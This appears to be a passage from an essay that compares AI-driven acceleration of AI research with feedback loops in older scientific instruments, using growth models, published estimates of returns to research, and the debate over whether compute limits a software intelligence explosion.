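Anthropic's own public estimate, in its August 2026 risk report, was slightly lower. The company said AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, but it could matter for how Anthropic manages risk. In its *Review of the "Risks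 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's figure also provides little information about work without clear answers, where tests like TASTE suggest that AI is weakest. Even so, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

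## How well the instrument loop describes AI research

AI systems help people build better AI systems, so AI research has a return link. Thermometers, vacuum gauges and clocks have return links too, and none of them set off runaway improvement. Some researchers think AI could. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at all such activities could design still better machines. His argument doesn't account for how quickly the design work gets harder.

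### A model of self-improvement

Let A be the capability of an instrument, such as the efficiency of AI software, and let E be the effort that people put in from outside. A simple model is

growth rate of A = c E A^(α−β)

where c is a constant, α measures how much a more capable instrument speeds up research, and β measures how fast further improvement gets harder. If α equals β, steady effort produces steady exponential growth.

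Suppose β is 1 and α is 0.3. Each time A doubles, the growth rate falls to 2^(−0.7), or 62 per cent, of what it was. To hold the pace, effort must rise about 1.6 times per doubling. If α is 1.2 instead, growth speeds up by about 15 per cent per doubling with no extra effort. The gap widens quickly:

| Doublings of A | Effort needed to hold the pace, α = 0.3 | Growth rate with constant effort, α = 1.2 |
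|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.15 times |
| 5 | 11 times | 2 times |
| 10 | 128 times | 4 times |

An α of 0.3 still describes a useful loop, because effort has to rise only 1.6 times each time instead of doubling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have feedback loops. They reserve "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, which in this model means that α exceeds β.

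### Why older instruments need more and more effort

The philosopher Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, compares science to exploration. Scientists start from the conditions in which people evolved and use telescopes, accelerators, vacuum pumps and refrigerators to explore more extreme temperatures, pressures, energies and field strengths. At each level of technology, they eventually reach a point Rescher calls discovery saturation, where they have found the major results within reach and need much more powerful equipment to find more.

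Rescher describes this as an "arms race against nature", in which costs keep rising because nobody gets credit for repeating old work. He quotes the example of the emanation electroscope, which measures how fast a gas loses its radioactivity. Researchers used it at the start of the twentieth century, graduate students by the mid-1930s and college classes by 1949. It reached high schools later, long after research laboratories had stopped using it.

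Absolute zero and the perfect vacuum also set limits, and Rescher thinks each step towards such a limit is much harder than the last. Refrigeration fits this pattern, since removing heat at 1.9 K takes at least 54 times as much work as at 77 K. But saturation does not always hold. Dicke's 1946 receiver could have detected the cosmic microwave background almost two decades before anyone did, so an old technology can still lead to a major discovery.

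In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured the escalation for computer chips. They found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports their estimate that research productivity declines by about 6.8 per cent a year.

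For chips, an 18-fold decline at 6.8 per cent a year takes about 41 years. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, gives the doubling time as two years, so 41 years is about 20 doublings, and effort rose by roughly 15 per cent with each doubling. That makes α − β in the model about −0.2 for chips. Engineers design chips with computers, so chips have a loop of their own, and this figure already includes its effect. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's measure of effort comes from research spending, so it covers equipment as well as people.

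Accelerators needed somewhat more. Between CERN's Proton Synchrotron and the LHC, collision energy rose about 2,000-fold, or 11 doublings, while the cost of a machine rose tenfold, or about 23 per cent per doubling. Even with the extra money, growth fell behind the trend in the Livingston plot. In both fields, research made the next improvement easier than it would otherwise have been, but progress still required more effort.

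### Estimates for AI

If AI did all AI research, better software would directly enlarge the research workforce, because the same chips could run more AI researchers. Economists then ask whether r, the ratio α/β, is above 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from past progress that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

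To work out how fast this might go, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives an α of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

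An α of 1.40 is higher than most such models allow. In those models, doubling the number of researchers at most doubles the pace, since some people duplicate each other's work. If better software only adds more AI researchers, α should not exceed 1. If α is 1 and the ratio stays the same, β is about 0.72. Growth then speeds up by 21 per cent per doubling, and the tenfold acceleration takes about two years instead of 17 months.

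The ratio itself is more doubtful. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects published estimates of r and adds a new one:

| Software studied | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, later study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
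| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five ranges include values of r below 1, where progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years in which compute grew rapidly. Some methods work much better at large scale, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from added compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and this omission would make them too low.

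Tadepalli also objects to treating AI researchers as interchangeable. A standard growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough, because the tasks AI cannot do still limit research if it only gets more efficient, and a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks if AI only learns to do more of them.

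Tadepalli estimates that AI is probably learning new tasks fast enough but that its efficiency gains are borderline. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the threshold of 2. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

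AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present loop is strong enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They estimate that it would be if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and staff estimate that their productivity rose about fourfold, which works out at 9 per cent a point. If the true gain was only twofold, the figure is 4 per cent.

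The 15 per cent threshold assumes an r of 1. With the table's value of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent. The staff's own estimate would just meet it, but a twofold gain still would not. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and expect the gain per point to keep rising. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is compatible with that conclusion because AI companies have kept adding people and chips.

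### Can research labour replace compute?

Most of these calculations ignore the compute that researchers need for experiments. Sceptics think this need for compute is the main obstacle. Nobody can reliably tell whether a new training method works without trying it, and a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting if the number of chips stayed the same.

Economists often describe such a trade-off with the formula

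S = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here S is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is research labour, with all three set to 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour cannot raise S above 2^(−1/ρ). That ceiling is 2 times today's pace if ρ is −1, about 6 times if it is −0.4, and 32 times if it is −0.2.

Epoch AI made this argument using a figure from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. It concluded that at that value, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. A few weeks after publishing Eth and Davidson's report, the research organisation Forethought published *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which quotes Epoch AI's argument and gives a long list of replies.

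One reply is that factory data are weak evidence about AI. In those studies the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could raise it many thousandfold. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Forethought finds a ceiling of six implausibly low, because abundant expert labour could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and speed up existing code.

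A stronger reply is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a way to run them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A summary of Eth and Davidson's report makes a similar point about training runs, which better algorithms have made cheaper in the past.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better software doesn't lead to more of them because companies use the savings to train larger models. Forethought replies that past progress counts against this argument. Over the previous decade, the number of such experiments fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

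That is good evidence against a strict version of the bottleneck, but it is not conclusive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales. If so, past progress may have depended on growth in compute, and researchers would have trouble recognising the next such change in small experiments. Epoch adds that better training data may explain most software progress, in which case "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name for it.

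An Alignment Forum comment on *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* raises a different problem for the sceptics. Compute for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while the labour of frontier researchers had grown by a factor of perhaps 1,000 or 10,000. If neither input can replace the other, labour should by now be the scarcer one, so adding more of it should help a great deal.

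Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer the question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should then buy much more compute per employee.

The elasticity of substitution measures this response as the percentage change in compute per employee when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. A software explosion is possible if the elasticity is above 1, but compute will probably prevent one if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the size of a leading model. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is indistinguishable from zero, and at zero,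 adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

Both results rest on 27 observations and a good deal of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. According to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be badly off.

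The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models, which cannot be inferred from past spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call for direct tests. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. In 2025, Forethought itself gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a very large software explosion, equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

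### What AI research has in common with instruments

Bottlenecks move in both instrument development and AI research. Electron microscopists knew how to correct their lenses in 1947 but had to wait for computers that could control the corrector. Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar in AI, with growth spurts that stall. Amdahl's law applies to training a model as it does to a research project. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute and AI improves only one, training can become at most twice as efficient. Gains are likely to come first where a computer can quickly test the result, as with AlphaEvolve's kernels, but some of those programs are already close to their limits.

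AI has an advantage over an electron microscope in dealing with bottlenecks, because a company can set the same model to work on whichever one is now slowing progress. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which fast enough automation outpaces such bottlenecks, although it covers improvements in hardware as well as software. The advantage is plausible but unmeasured because, as they add, nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

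AI research also depends heavily on outside inputs. Graphics processors were developed for computer games, and investors pay for most of the data centres. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46 per cent of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and additional compute for the rest. By that measure, AI has relied on outside inputs about as much as radio telescopes did.

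The money may not always come from outside. AI companies sell what their research produces and can spend the revenue on more chips, much as Edison's lamp factory paid for better pumps. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model, but note that companies' spending still depends largely on investors' expectations. The loop is also slow, and other people can interrupt it. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

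Many discoveries made with AI do nothing to improve AI, just as discovering the Higgs boson did nothing to improve the Large Hadron Collider. Biologists and crystallographers use AlphaFold's predictions, but knowing the shape of a protein does not help anyone train a neural network. Most theorems in pure mathematics would not help either, however important they were.

Even a faster algorithm may not help AI research. Suppose a program's running time grows as the square of the length of a list, and AI finds a method that lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, the new method would save less than 2 per cent of the time, even if it had no extra overhead. It would halve the time only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Theorists might still care a great deal that the exponent could be lowered at all.

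Such work might still help AI indirectly. Chan and colleagues describe how models improve at mathematics and coding by making many attempts and learning from the ones that a computer confirms are correct. Trying to prove a hard theorem could provide this kind of training even if nobody ever applies the theorem. AI would then improve through the practice rather than the discovery, which has no close parallel in the history of telescopes or accelerators.

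### What is different about AI

People usually have to do the reasoning when they use an instrument. A telescope can reveal quasars, but an astronomer has to realise that they would make good reference points. AI can suggest the idea, write the code and run the experiment, so improving it can speed up many steps of research at once. Chan and colleagues consider this the main difference from earlier feedback loops, such as the use of computers to design better chips. In the model, α can therefore rise as AI takes on more of the work.

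The difference is currently smaller than it sounds. People still choose most of the goals at AI companies, and leading models did little better than chance at picking the stronger of two research proposals. People did not do all the design work on older instruments either, since computers guided the machining of parts for the electron-lens correctors. But no microscope was on course to take over the microscopist's job, whereas the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in about five months.

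AI's cycle times are also much shorter. Fountain clocks took seven to eleven years to benefit from the discovery of extra-cold atoms, and superconducting magnets took half a century. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives a range of seconds to decades for AI. An AI agent can rewrite the software that organises its own work in seconds. A better method for a model's main training takes months to bring benefits, and a successor to the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same.

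Ord also shows that cycle time limits how explosive growth can be. With an α of 1.2, the simple model predicts that capability will become infinite in less than eight years if the first doubling takes one year. It predicts this because it assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. In reality there is a delay before an improved system can help to build the next one, and capability can become infinite in finite time only if that delay shrinks towards zero fast enough.

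In a toy example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. If no cycle could take less than three months, about the length of a large training run, they would be 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed would then rise 16-fold a year. A minimum cycle time prevents infinite speed, but growth could still be extremely fast until something else stopped it.

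Building another LHC would cost billions of francs, but a company can copy an AI model in the time it takes to copy a large file, and then pays only to run it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. They divide the number of tokens (short pieces of text) its computers can generate in a day, about 10 trillion, by the number models use on a research task that might take a person up to eight hours, roughly 500,000.

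That calculation assumes that AI researchers are as good as human experts and that they run on all the computers now serving OpenAI's customers. The 20 million would also have to share the chips available for experiments. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so each AI researcher would get thousands of times less experimental compute than a human researcher does now. Some problems also have to be solved in order, and extra workers cannot help with a step that nobody can start yet. Unlike other instruments, AI researchers can be copied cheaply, but how much this helps research depends on the unresolved dispute about compute.

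Finally, people often judge AI by benchmarks they wrote themselves, whereas a better telescope shows more of the natural world. Ord points out that the choice of scale can decide whether progress looks explosive. Chess programs have improved at a fairly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating system. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Similarly, the average number of tasks between failures goes to infinity as a program approaches 100 per cent reliability, but an infinite score would only mean that the program had stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

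Early thermometers had this problem too. Equal steps on one were not always equal on another, until Thomson found a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular liquid or gas. AI researchers have no comparable definition of capability. They do have some tests that no benchmark designer controls, such as whether a program runs faster or whether a predicted protein structure matches one that a laboratory measures later. But these tests cover only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could start improving rapidly at optimising its own software while making much slower progress on work that is harder to check.

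### Human checking under strain

Faster research also produces more results for people to check. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have looser standards than the main conference, but people still had to review the paper, and software can write papers much faster than people can review them.

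Journals and websites could limit how many papers each person submits, but that would not hold down the total if enough people submitted a paper or two. A field that measures its progress in papers might seem to be accelerating, while the number of checked results grows only as fast as the supply of moderators and reviewers.

Computers can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a language such as Lean. But most findings in AI research are claims that one training method works better than another, and checking them properly means running the experiments again, which takes compute. An AI company can test such a method on its own models without waiting for a moderator or reviewer, so the strain on human checkers probably slows public science more than it slows the companies.
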